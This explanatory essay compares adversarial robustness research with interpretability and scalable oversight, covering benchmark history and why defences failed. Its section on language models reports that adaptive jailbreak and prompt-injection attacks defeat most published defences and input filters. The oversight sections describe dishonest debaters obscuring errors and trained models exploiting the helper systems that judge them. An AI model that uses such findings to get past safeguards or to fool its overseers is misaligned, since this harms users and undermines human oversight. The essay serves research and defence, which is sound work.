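# How adversarial robustness differs from interpretability and scalable oversight as a research problem

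## What are the three research problems, and what would make the comparison fair?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot easily check unaided. Researchers have worked on robustness for more than ten years and published thousands of papers, with limited success, and some people now use that record to predict how interpretability and oversight research will go. How reliable that prediction is depends on what the problems have in common.

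### Adversarial robustness

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added to the pixels, the same classifier labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

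Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the faint pattern's effect to many small changes adding up. Much of what a neural network does is multiply each number in its input by a weight and add up the products. Suppose a picture consists of 100,000 numbers, each weight has a size of about 0.01, and an attacker may change each number by at most 0.007. If the attacker moves every number in the direction that raises the sum, the sum shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000, which is 7. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 0.02. A tester who tries small random changes will therefore almost never find the damaging one.

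Training on noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it got 89.4% of their adversarial examples wrong. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise). Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, at least against that method of attack.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

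$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A picture is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that pictures and labels come from. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $\mathcal{D}$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one change, which is to let an attacker alter each picture before the network receives it:

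$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The new symbol $\delta$ is a perturbation, a small change to the picture, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In the inner "max", the attacker finds, for each picture, the allowed perturbation that does the most damage. In the outer "min", the defender finds parameters that keep this worst-case damage small on average. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Position* that in early image work $\mathcal{S}$ was often as simple as "move each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range". Such a choice is part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and may change.

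If training could push the second quantity close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation would fool the network. This is a worst-case criterion, which measures performance on the most damaging input allowed, whereas ordinary training uses an average-case criterion, which measures typical performance on the inputs that occur. The robust objective still averages over pictures, though, and it covers the worst case only within $\mathcal{S}$. If an attacker rotates the cat, the rotation may fall outside $\mathcal{S}$, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

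### Interpretability

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Together the activations determine what the model writes, but nobody designed any one of them to mean anything.

Looking for whatever raises the number for a single neuron, one position in the list, works poorly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations (a characteristic mixture of many neurons). This would work because only a few concepts are present at once. Researchers call a pattern of internal activity a feature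 when they take it to represent one concept, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a short list of active features. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations $a$ by

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

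where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(a)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training penalises the gap between $a$ and its approximation, and it also penalises the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, which keeps the list short.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on images of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

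People want different things from such a list. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour, such as why the model mentioned San Francisco, can point to the bridge feature, then turn it up or down and see whether the output changes. For this purpose, a good explanation of a single behaviour is a success, even if the rest of the network remains unexplained.

An auditor looking for a hidden flaw needs more luck. If a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, the auditor has to find a feature connected with the phrase or the insecure code, and may miss it. But once the auditor finds the flaw, anyone can confirm it by typing the phrase and inspecting the code.

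A claim that a network has no flaw covers everything in it, so a single overlooked mechanism can make the claim false. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the hope that listing every feature of a model would give researchers a way to establish that the model will not do certain harmful things. Existing lists are far from complete. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations of the layer they studied, so up to 35% may be unexplained. Even a complete list would not fully settle whether a model will do something harmful. The same researchers found features related to lying and deception, but warned that a model can represent lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

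A prediction that "interpretability will go the way of robustness" is hard to assess without knowing which aim of interpretability it concerns. Proving that a model has no flaws clearly resembles the robust objective, with its guarantee over every allowed perturbation, but explaining why a model mentioned a bridge resembles it very little.

### Scalable oversight

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for the problem of getting safe behaviour when the designer has only limited access to the true objective. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The people in the office know what they have lost, but the robot cannot keep asking them.

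Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In the cleaning robot example, someone knows the right answer, and the difficulty is the time or money it takes to ask them. Supervising a system that outperforms us is harder because there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

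The older version of the problem remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also find no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so oversight has little practical record to compare with that of robustness.

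*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a supervisor might cope with work that is hard to check. An AI system submits a software change too large and complicated for the human judge to realistically read and understand in full. A second AI system claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The dispute narrows to which version of the library the company has installed, and the judge can look that up. A known weakness of this procedure, called debate, is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent cannot locate the error, even when both sides know there is one.

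*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem using a function $f$ that takes a situation $x$ and returns the right action $y$. This function is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. We want to train a model to compute $f$ and to check that it does.

In scalable oversight, the supervisor lacks the correct label $y$, whereas in the robust objective of Mądry and colleagues, every picture comes with it. The defender knows that a picture of a cat shows a cat, and the whole difficulty is making the network keep that answer under attack.

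### Reasoning from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes people use to predict the outcome of a new one. For example, a town can estimate how long its new bridge will take to build by looking up how long the last ten took. This makes sense if the causes of delay on those bridges, such as soft ground or disputes with landowners, are likely to recur. If all ten ran late because of a steel shortage that has since ended, their delays are weak evidence that the new bridge will also be late.

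Robustness is a single case, and people cite it because it went badly, so it is a weak basis for forecasting progress in interpretability or oversight. Someone could use the same method with speech recognition or Go, where neural networks improved quickly, and get an optimistic forecast. We can't tell which precedent to use from the track records alone. We have to know why robustness research was slow, then look for those causes in interpretability and in oversight separately.

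Rando and colleagues write that the field has struggled even to fully understand why adversarial examples exist. If researchers don't quite know what went wrong, the same cause may also be present in the next problem, especially since it involves the same kind of network. I think this justifies starting with some pessimism.

This evidence is weak, though, and researchers should set it aside wherever they can identify a cause and show that it is absent. The most likely causes are an opponent who adapts to each new defence, a requirement to succeed in the worst case, and misleading measures of progress.

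Carlini argues that the image problem was the easy one, because everyone agreed on the goal and a standard optimisation method could search for attacks automatically. If researchers couldn't solve that problem, they should do worse on vaguer ones, and nobody has a formula for "never gives instructions for building a bomb". The argument is strong for his own example, a chatbot that must refuse a harmful request however a user phrases it, because that is the robustness problem with words in place of pixels. It applies less well to interpretability. The image problem was not vague, so vagueness cannot be what slowed progress on it. Vagueness is a separate obstacle, and the robustness record doesn't show how much it would slow research.

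### Likeness and dependence

Carlini ends with a different kind of advice, that researchers should avoid problems that are a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem. Such a problem depends on robustness because no one can solve it without solving robustness too. Slow progress on robustness therefore directly holds it back, whether or not the two problems are hard for the same reasons.

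The argument that the other problems depend on robustness is clearest for oversight. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) notes that most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system use a second, helper system to train or check it. If the helper's verdicts serve as the training signal, training favours whatever earns a good verdict, including outputs that exploit the helper's mistakes. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) describes this as a "student" model putting pressure on its "teacher". FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation, by judgement rather than measurement, as high for scalable oversight and low to medium for auditing tools, which include tools for inspecting a model's internals. A tool that only inspects a finished model supplies no training signal, and the model has at most indirect control over the weights being inspected.

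Dependence also comes in degrees. A helper has to withstand only the pressure that one particular system puts on it, which may be much less than an unlimited attacker could apply, and people can correct the helper during training. FAR.AI itself was most hopeful about methods that would tolerate a vulnerable helper. It is unclear how much tolerance is possible. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most $d$ mistakes, while $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d \times k$. These specially built cases do not show that real judges' errors multiply this way, but they do rule out a general guarantee that a few wrong verdicts will do only a little harm.

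Adversarial vulnerability and the difficulty of interpreting networks may share a cause. In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition (the overlap of features) formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. When features overlap, an attacker can disturb an important one by slightly changing many others. If large models behave the same way, the overlap that makes their activations hard to interpret also contributes to their vulnerability, and progress on either problem might help with the other. Training the small networks on adversarial examples did reduce superposition, although removing it entirely took perturbations 80% as large as the input. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted that there are compelling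 explanations that don't involve it.

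## What did a decade of robustness research achieve, and why was it slow?

Robustness research was slow in two ways. Most published defences failed when outsiders re-tested them, and the one approach that worked, adversarial training, has improved slowly. Adversarial training trains a network on new adversarial examples generated as it learns. The best network it has produced still gets about a quarter of the pictures in a simple benchmark wrong under attack. The two problems may have different causes, so it helps to consider them separately.

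### Defences that failed when outsiders tested them

An attacker who has a network's parameters can usually find adversarial examples by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network, but changing the pixels of an image to raise the loss instead of changing the parameters to lower it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasts this with compiled software, where no such procedure exists and people have to find the bugs one by one. Having such a procedure should have made defences easy to test.

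Researchers repeatedly overestimated their defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had argued that each defence would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless, so the usual search stalled even though adversarial examples still existed. Some of the seven included a step with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, or passed the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

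Once the three researchers had worked around these obstacles, six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly. Four of them, used on their own, left the network with 0% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. With the version by Mądry and colleagues, the network still classified 47% of pictures correctly, consistent with what they had claimed.

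Testing habits then improved. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent, peer-reviewed defences from the top three machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. In most cases they brought accuracy down to that of a network without the defence. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how many defences fail overall.

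Carlini gave a more recent example in his 2024 talk, a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. Its classifier got 92% of ordinary test pictures right. When he ran the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures he tried, which showed that the attack was changing the pictures in the wrong direction. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

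### The best results, year by year

Carlini expected the complaint that anyone can find a bad paper, so he turned to the best work in the field. The standard record is *RobustBench*, a leaderboard maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Models are scored on robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they still classify correctly under the strongest attack tried within those limits. Most scores come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks released in 2020, and the maintainers replace a score if someone finds an attack that lowers it.

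The table below gives the best new entry for each year. The 2018 figure, for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, comes from a late-2020 copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Year of entry | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
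| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 in the next four years. Carlini said the 2020 figures had made him optimistic, because extrapolating them in a straight line gave about 90% by the time of his talk. By then the field had produced more than nine thousand papers, and he called the progress since 2020 a plateau. "Slowdown" might be fairer, since the score started rising again in 2023, but it stayed far below that projection.

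The 2024 entry is still at the top. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. (He gives 75.28% for a different model, MeanSparse, which the leaderboard lists at 73.10%. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack.)

Adversarial training raised the best score on the same test from 0.00%, the score of a network with ordinary training, to nearly 75%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the best score rose from 29.22% for a 2019 model to 59.68% for one posted in December 2023. The ImageNet test sets a smaller limit on the attacker, 4/255.

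### The move to language models

By the time of the 2024 record, much of the field had moved on to chatbots and other systems built on language models. These systems face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

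Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against these attacks. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, it rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that screen the model's inputs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found similar results for AI agents that browse the web, with average success rates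 of about 92% across 21 combinations of agent and defence.

These are mostly tests of one defence at a time, whereas companies protect their deployed models with several layers, such as input and output filters and further training of the model, and often patch a model soon after someone reports a new attack. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content, and that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, likewise note that breaking a language model can take considerable manual effort, even when the attacker may write anything. A safeguard that stops casual attackers and takes skilled ones days to break is worth having, but it is not what robustness researchers were trying to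 achieve. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, including when they combined several, and concluded that filters are useful but limited.

The size of the gain is also hard to measure, because outsiders cannot examine a layered commercial system closely and the system may change between tests. Rando and colleagues make this point as part of a broader argument that language models made robustness harder to define, solve and evaluate.

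The first difficulty is defining failure. An image classifier either labels a picture of a cat "cat" or it doesn't, but people disagree about which of a language model's answers are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it. A model can then get a bad robustness score for behaving the same way it does when nobody attacks it.

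Limits on the attacker are also hard to set. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had a natural reason to keep changes small, because if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A chatbot should refuse to help with a bomb whatever the user types, so there is no original input to stay close to. Many researchers also let the attacker retrain the chatbot's model. This would have been pointless with image classifiers, because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

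The problem is harder for language models because neither attackers nor defenders have a good search method. Text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker can't shift a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and there is no formula for "harmfulness". Automated attacks on image classifiers beat anything a person could devise, but people are still better at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selection of cases. An automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. The lack of a good automated search also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs strong attacks that a computer can generate during training. Without them, developers train on attacks they already know.

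Nobody can grade every answer by hand, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, which makes evaluation less reliable. Rando and colleagues point out that the judge may itself be open to attack, so an attack that fools both the judge and the model being tested would look like a failure. They also note that a designer could build the judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score, so evaluators have to measure usefulness too, which is hard because people use these models in so many different ways.

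Researchers also lost a useful check on their work when they turned to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should be able to fool any classifier, so if a defence still seems to work, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check is unreliable for language models because even unlimited attacks on them often fail, for lack of a good search method.

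Rando and colleagues discuss several counterarguments. One is that the problem only looks harder because researchers have stopped working on a toy version of it. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because a model must never produce certain outputs, whereas a classifier must still label a picture "guacamole" when it shows guacamole. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so "never" is still hard to define and test. The first argument seems better to me, but it implies that the real problem is harder than the toy version, and nobody has solved the toy version.

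### Attackers who adapt

The most familiar explanation for this record is that the attacker moves second. Once a designer publishes a defence, attackers can study it for as long as they like. Athalye and colleagues point out that the defender has to show that no attack works, so an attacker needs to find only one that does.

The results for language models are strong evidence that this matters. On the same kind of task, the same defence goes from a 1% or 2% failure rate to over 95% when the attack is no longer fixed. An adaptive attacker can have both feedback from the system and knowledge of the defence, and the results for MELON, one of the 12 defences, help separate their effects. Attackers who could see how the system responded, but knew nothing about the defence, succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of how the defence worked, they succeeded 95% of the time. In this one case,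 then, repeated tries with feedback accounted for most of the attackers' success, and keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

Adaptation is a much weaker explanation for the slow progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each model and image, but it follows the same procedure every time, and in most cases nobody has redesigned it to beat a particular entry. Designers have known the procedure since 2020 and could prepare for it. Even so, out of every 100 test images, the top model gets about 6 wrong with no attack and another 20 wrong under attack. If adaptive attackers were the only obstacle, designers should have been able to beat a fixed, public attack by now.

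### The worst-case criterion

Croce and colleagues keep a second leaderboard that is closer to an average-case test than their worst-case table is. It uses CIFAR-10 pictures with common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, which nobody chose with a particular model in mind.

On that leaderboard, an ordinary network scores 73.46%, and by 2021 the best model had reached 92.78%, within 4 points of its accuracy on clean pictures. In the worst-case table, the best model from 2021 scored 66.56%, and even the 2024 record is 20 points below the same model's clean accuracy. Both rankings use pictures from the same collection and similar kinds of networks.

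This is good evidence that the criterion accounts for much of the difficulty, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The two tests differ in more than whether someone searches for the worst input, because a foggy picture is also much further from the original than 8/255. Rando and colleagues see the same divide in language models, where they think developers may be making progress against average-case failures but worst-case security has barely improved.

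### Weak testing

Schwinn and colleagues blame the lack of progress largely on researchers concentrating on improving benchmark numbers and paying too little attention to whether the numbers were right. The re-evaluations of 2018, 2020 and 2025 support this view, as do the results from AutoAttack. Its creators re-tested more than 50 defences and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points, according to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026). On the late-2020 copy of the leaderboard, two defences from major conferences score below 0.3%.

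Bad tests made ineffective defences look good, and they also hid the harm that some defences did when added to adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several research groups had combined their own defence with adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives by itself. The groups had trained against an attack too weak to find the real adversarial examples, and because they tested with the same attack, they concluded that the combination worked. Such results gave other researchers no sound basis for further work.

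Weak testing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though, because progress slowed once a good test existed. The large gains came before AutoAttack and the leaderboard arrived in 2020. The easy improvements may already have been gone by then, but that would mean the remaining ones were hard for some other reason. Weak testing explains why so many of the nine thousand papers added so little, but not why the scores of people who tested properly and built on a method that worked have been stuck in the 60s and 70s.

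The leaderboard also had to exclude some kinds of defence to be reliable. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying a picture, because a standard attack can test only these. An expert would have to test any other kind by hand.

### A hard learning problem

Perhaps learning to be robust is just very expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, hold the CIFAR-10 record and have tried to work out what it would take to go further. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial picture data and fitted a formula to the results. For training pictures of perfect quality, it is

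$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss (which here includes the loss under attack), $N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ stays. In terms of accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness will rise slowly and then level off near 90%.

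The record-setting model trained on 300 million artificial images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance the same way would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues translate into 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That figure is a rough extrapolation, since it extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude and a better training method would change it. It is still a discouraging estimate of what more money could achieve with the current method.

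In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric reason for the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. They estimate that real photographs of cats occupy a region of that space with about 20 dimensions. The points that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat", most of which look like noise to a person, occupy a region with about 3,060 dimensions. A region that large comes close to almost every point in the space, including every picture of a dog, so a small change to a dog picture is enough to make the network label it "cat".

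They work this out for a simplified case in which the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With $D = 3072$ and $d = 20$, this is about 509, almost as large as the typical squared distance between two random points (512). With $d = 3060$, it is 2. A second term, which depends on the size of the ellipsoid, keeps the total from vanishing, but in the simulations the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

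If this is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even in the most robust ones, the dimension was still far above that of real photographs. The evidence is a correlation, so training for robustness might reduce the dimension even if high dimension doesn't cause the vulnerability. The explanation also fits with how demanding adversarial training is, since the network has to learn to reject an enormous number of inputs that never occur in ordinary data.

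Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, and found average losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attacks allowed. A company may well prefer a vulnerable model to a loss that large. But on CIFAR-10, the loss has become small for the best models. The record holder classifies 93.68% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison. Lost accuracy therefore looks like a weaker explanation for the slow progress than the data and computation that robust training requires.

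Of the candidate explanations, the difficulty of learning best explains why the score stays low even when researchers test honestly and the attack is public. It overlaps with the worst-case criterion, because most of the extra data and computation goes into getting every allowed variation right. Researchers working on other problems may not face this difficulty at all if they don't need worst-case success.

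### A benchmark narrower than the aim

Researchers chose 8/255 as the limit on changes because it was simple and because a model that fails there can't be robust in any broader sense. Broader robustness was their real goal, and success on the benchmark wouldn't have been enough to achieve it.

Adversarially trained networks can do much worse than ordinary ones on images altered in other ways. In an example from Croce and colleagues' instructions for using their models, an ordinary network gets 74.4% of pictures with severe artificial fog right, while three adversarially trained networks get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over all kinds of corruption, though, adversarial training does help. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. If the attacker could pick the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing, even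 where their average scores had improved. Such results depend on how strong the strongest attack in the set is, but they show that a good score against one type of attack guarantees little about the others.

The benchmark also understates the models' robustness in one respect. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their best network, and the people often got them wrong too, because the attack had changed the pictures so much that the original labels no longer fitted. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on the attacked pictures is around 90%. By that estimate, the record is about 16 points below human performance, compared with 26 points below a perfect score.

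Narrow benchmarks made the field's progress look both better and worse than it was, but they are a less convincing explanation for why progress was slow. Narrowing a problem normally makes it easier, and researchers struggled even with the narrow version. Rando and colleagues and, separately, Schwinn and colleagues recommend more problems of this kind for language models, because a small, well-defined problem at least lets people see whether they are making progress.

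### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini addressed his talk to people who work on AI alignment, and he thought the differences between their field and his mostly make their work harder. One reason is that there is no formula for "never gives instructions for building a bomb". Another is that gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually as an attack gets closer to working, and a function that returns 1 when the model gives such instructions and 0 when it doesn't wouldn't provide one. Researchers can substitute a quantity that does change gradually, such as how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing to help. But if a search using that substitute fails, some other wording of the request may still succeed.

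Carlini said that he could find out in two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but that he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to do this for a language model. He therefore expected alignment researchers to publish defences that nobody could check, and to repeat the history of his own field in a worse form. The 2025 tests partly support his view. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that all 12 defences were inadequate, but they needed people as well as automated attacks, and when a team like that fails to break a defence, it still won't know whether the defence is sound.

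Carlini, answering a question, agreed that a text prompt has far fewer dimensions than a picture. A prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary, while a picture has about a million numbers that can vary continuously. This difference might make language models much easier to defend, but Carlini worried that nobody would be able to tell if someone had succeeded.

He said there were many ways to follow his advice to avoid problems that include adversarial examples, but he did not list them. He did suggest that his own field may have asked for too much by giving the attacker complete access to the model and the freedom to change any pixel. Together with the evidence on the causes, this suggests looking for problems in which nobody chooses the inputs after studying the method, or in which a method can fail occasionally and still be useful.

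## Is anything working against the interpretability researcher?

In most interpretability research, nothing works against the researcher. The designer of a robustness defence has to commit to it before attackers choose their inputs, whereas a researcher who studies a finished network chooses a method after training has fixed the weights. The weights don't change in response to that choice, so if the first method fails, the researcher can try ten more on the same network.

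### The advantage of moving last

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, describes the advantages interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. A neuroscientist can record from only some of a brain's neurons, with noise, and for a limited number of stimuli. Someone who studies an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map wouldn't show how strong the connections are. Interpretability researchers can read both the connections and their strengths directly from the network. They can also switch a neuron off, force it to a chosen value or rewrite part of the network, and see what happens.

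Interpretability researchers can also all study the same network. Olah and his collaborators found that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier, detects cars, and anyone else can build on that. The finding will stay true of that network, whereas a robustness defence can lose its value on the day someone publishes a better attack.

Olah's list also includes a technique for finding what a neuron responds to. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the neuron responds strongly. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron detects more than an ear. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples. Full access to the weights makes the attacker stronger in robustness research, but in interpretability there may be no attacker, so the access helps only the researcher.

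This is a strong argument, but being easier than neuroscience is a low standard. Some of the advantages are largest for image networks. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough to study one at a time. Nothing in a large language model is that small. At a neuroscience conference in 2026, Olah again argued that language models are easier to study than brains. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by an attendee, agrees but also mentions Jonas and Kording's 2017 conclusion that a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor. Engineers had designed every connection in that device, so complete access is not enough for understanding.

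Like interpretability researchers, robustness researchers had complete access to their own networks and could run as many experiments as they liked. The main difference between the two fields is that nobody uses the same access to undo the interpretability researcher's work.

Researchers move last only until the developer trains the network further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, and then continued training the network. Within 1,500 steps, the probes were close to guessing. The activations still contained the information, and a simple correction, a linear map plus an offset fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Interpretability tools need this kind of maintenance, but this drift is much easier to deal with than an attacker because it isn't aimed at the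 tool's weak points.

### Networks under no pressure to hide anything

Superposition makes a language model's activations hard to read, but nobody has arranged them to mislead the researcher. Ordinary training rewards the model for its output, whether or not anyone can read its activations.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a tool made from two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English explanation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone.

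In one conversation, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations in five languages, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model later switched to, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

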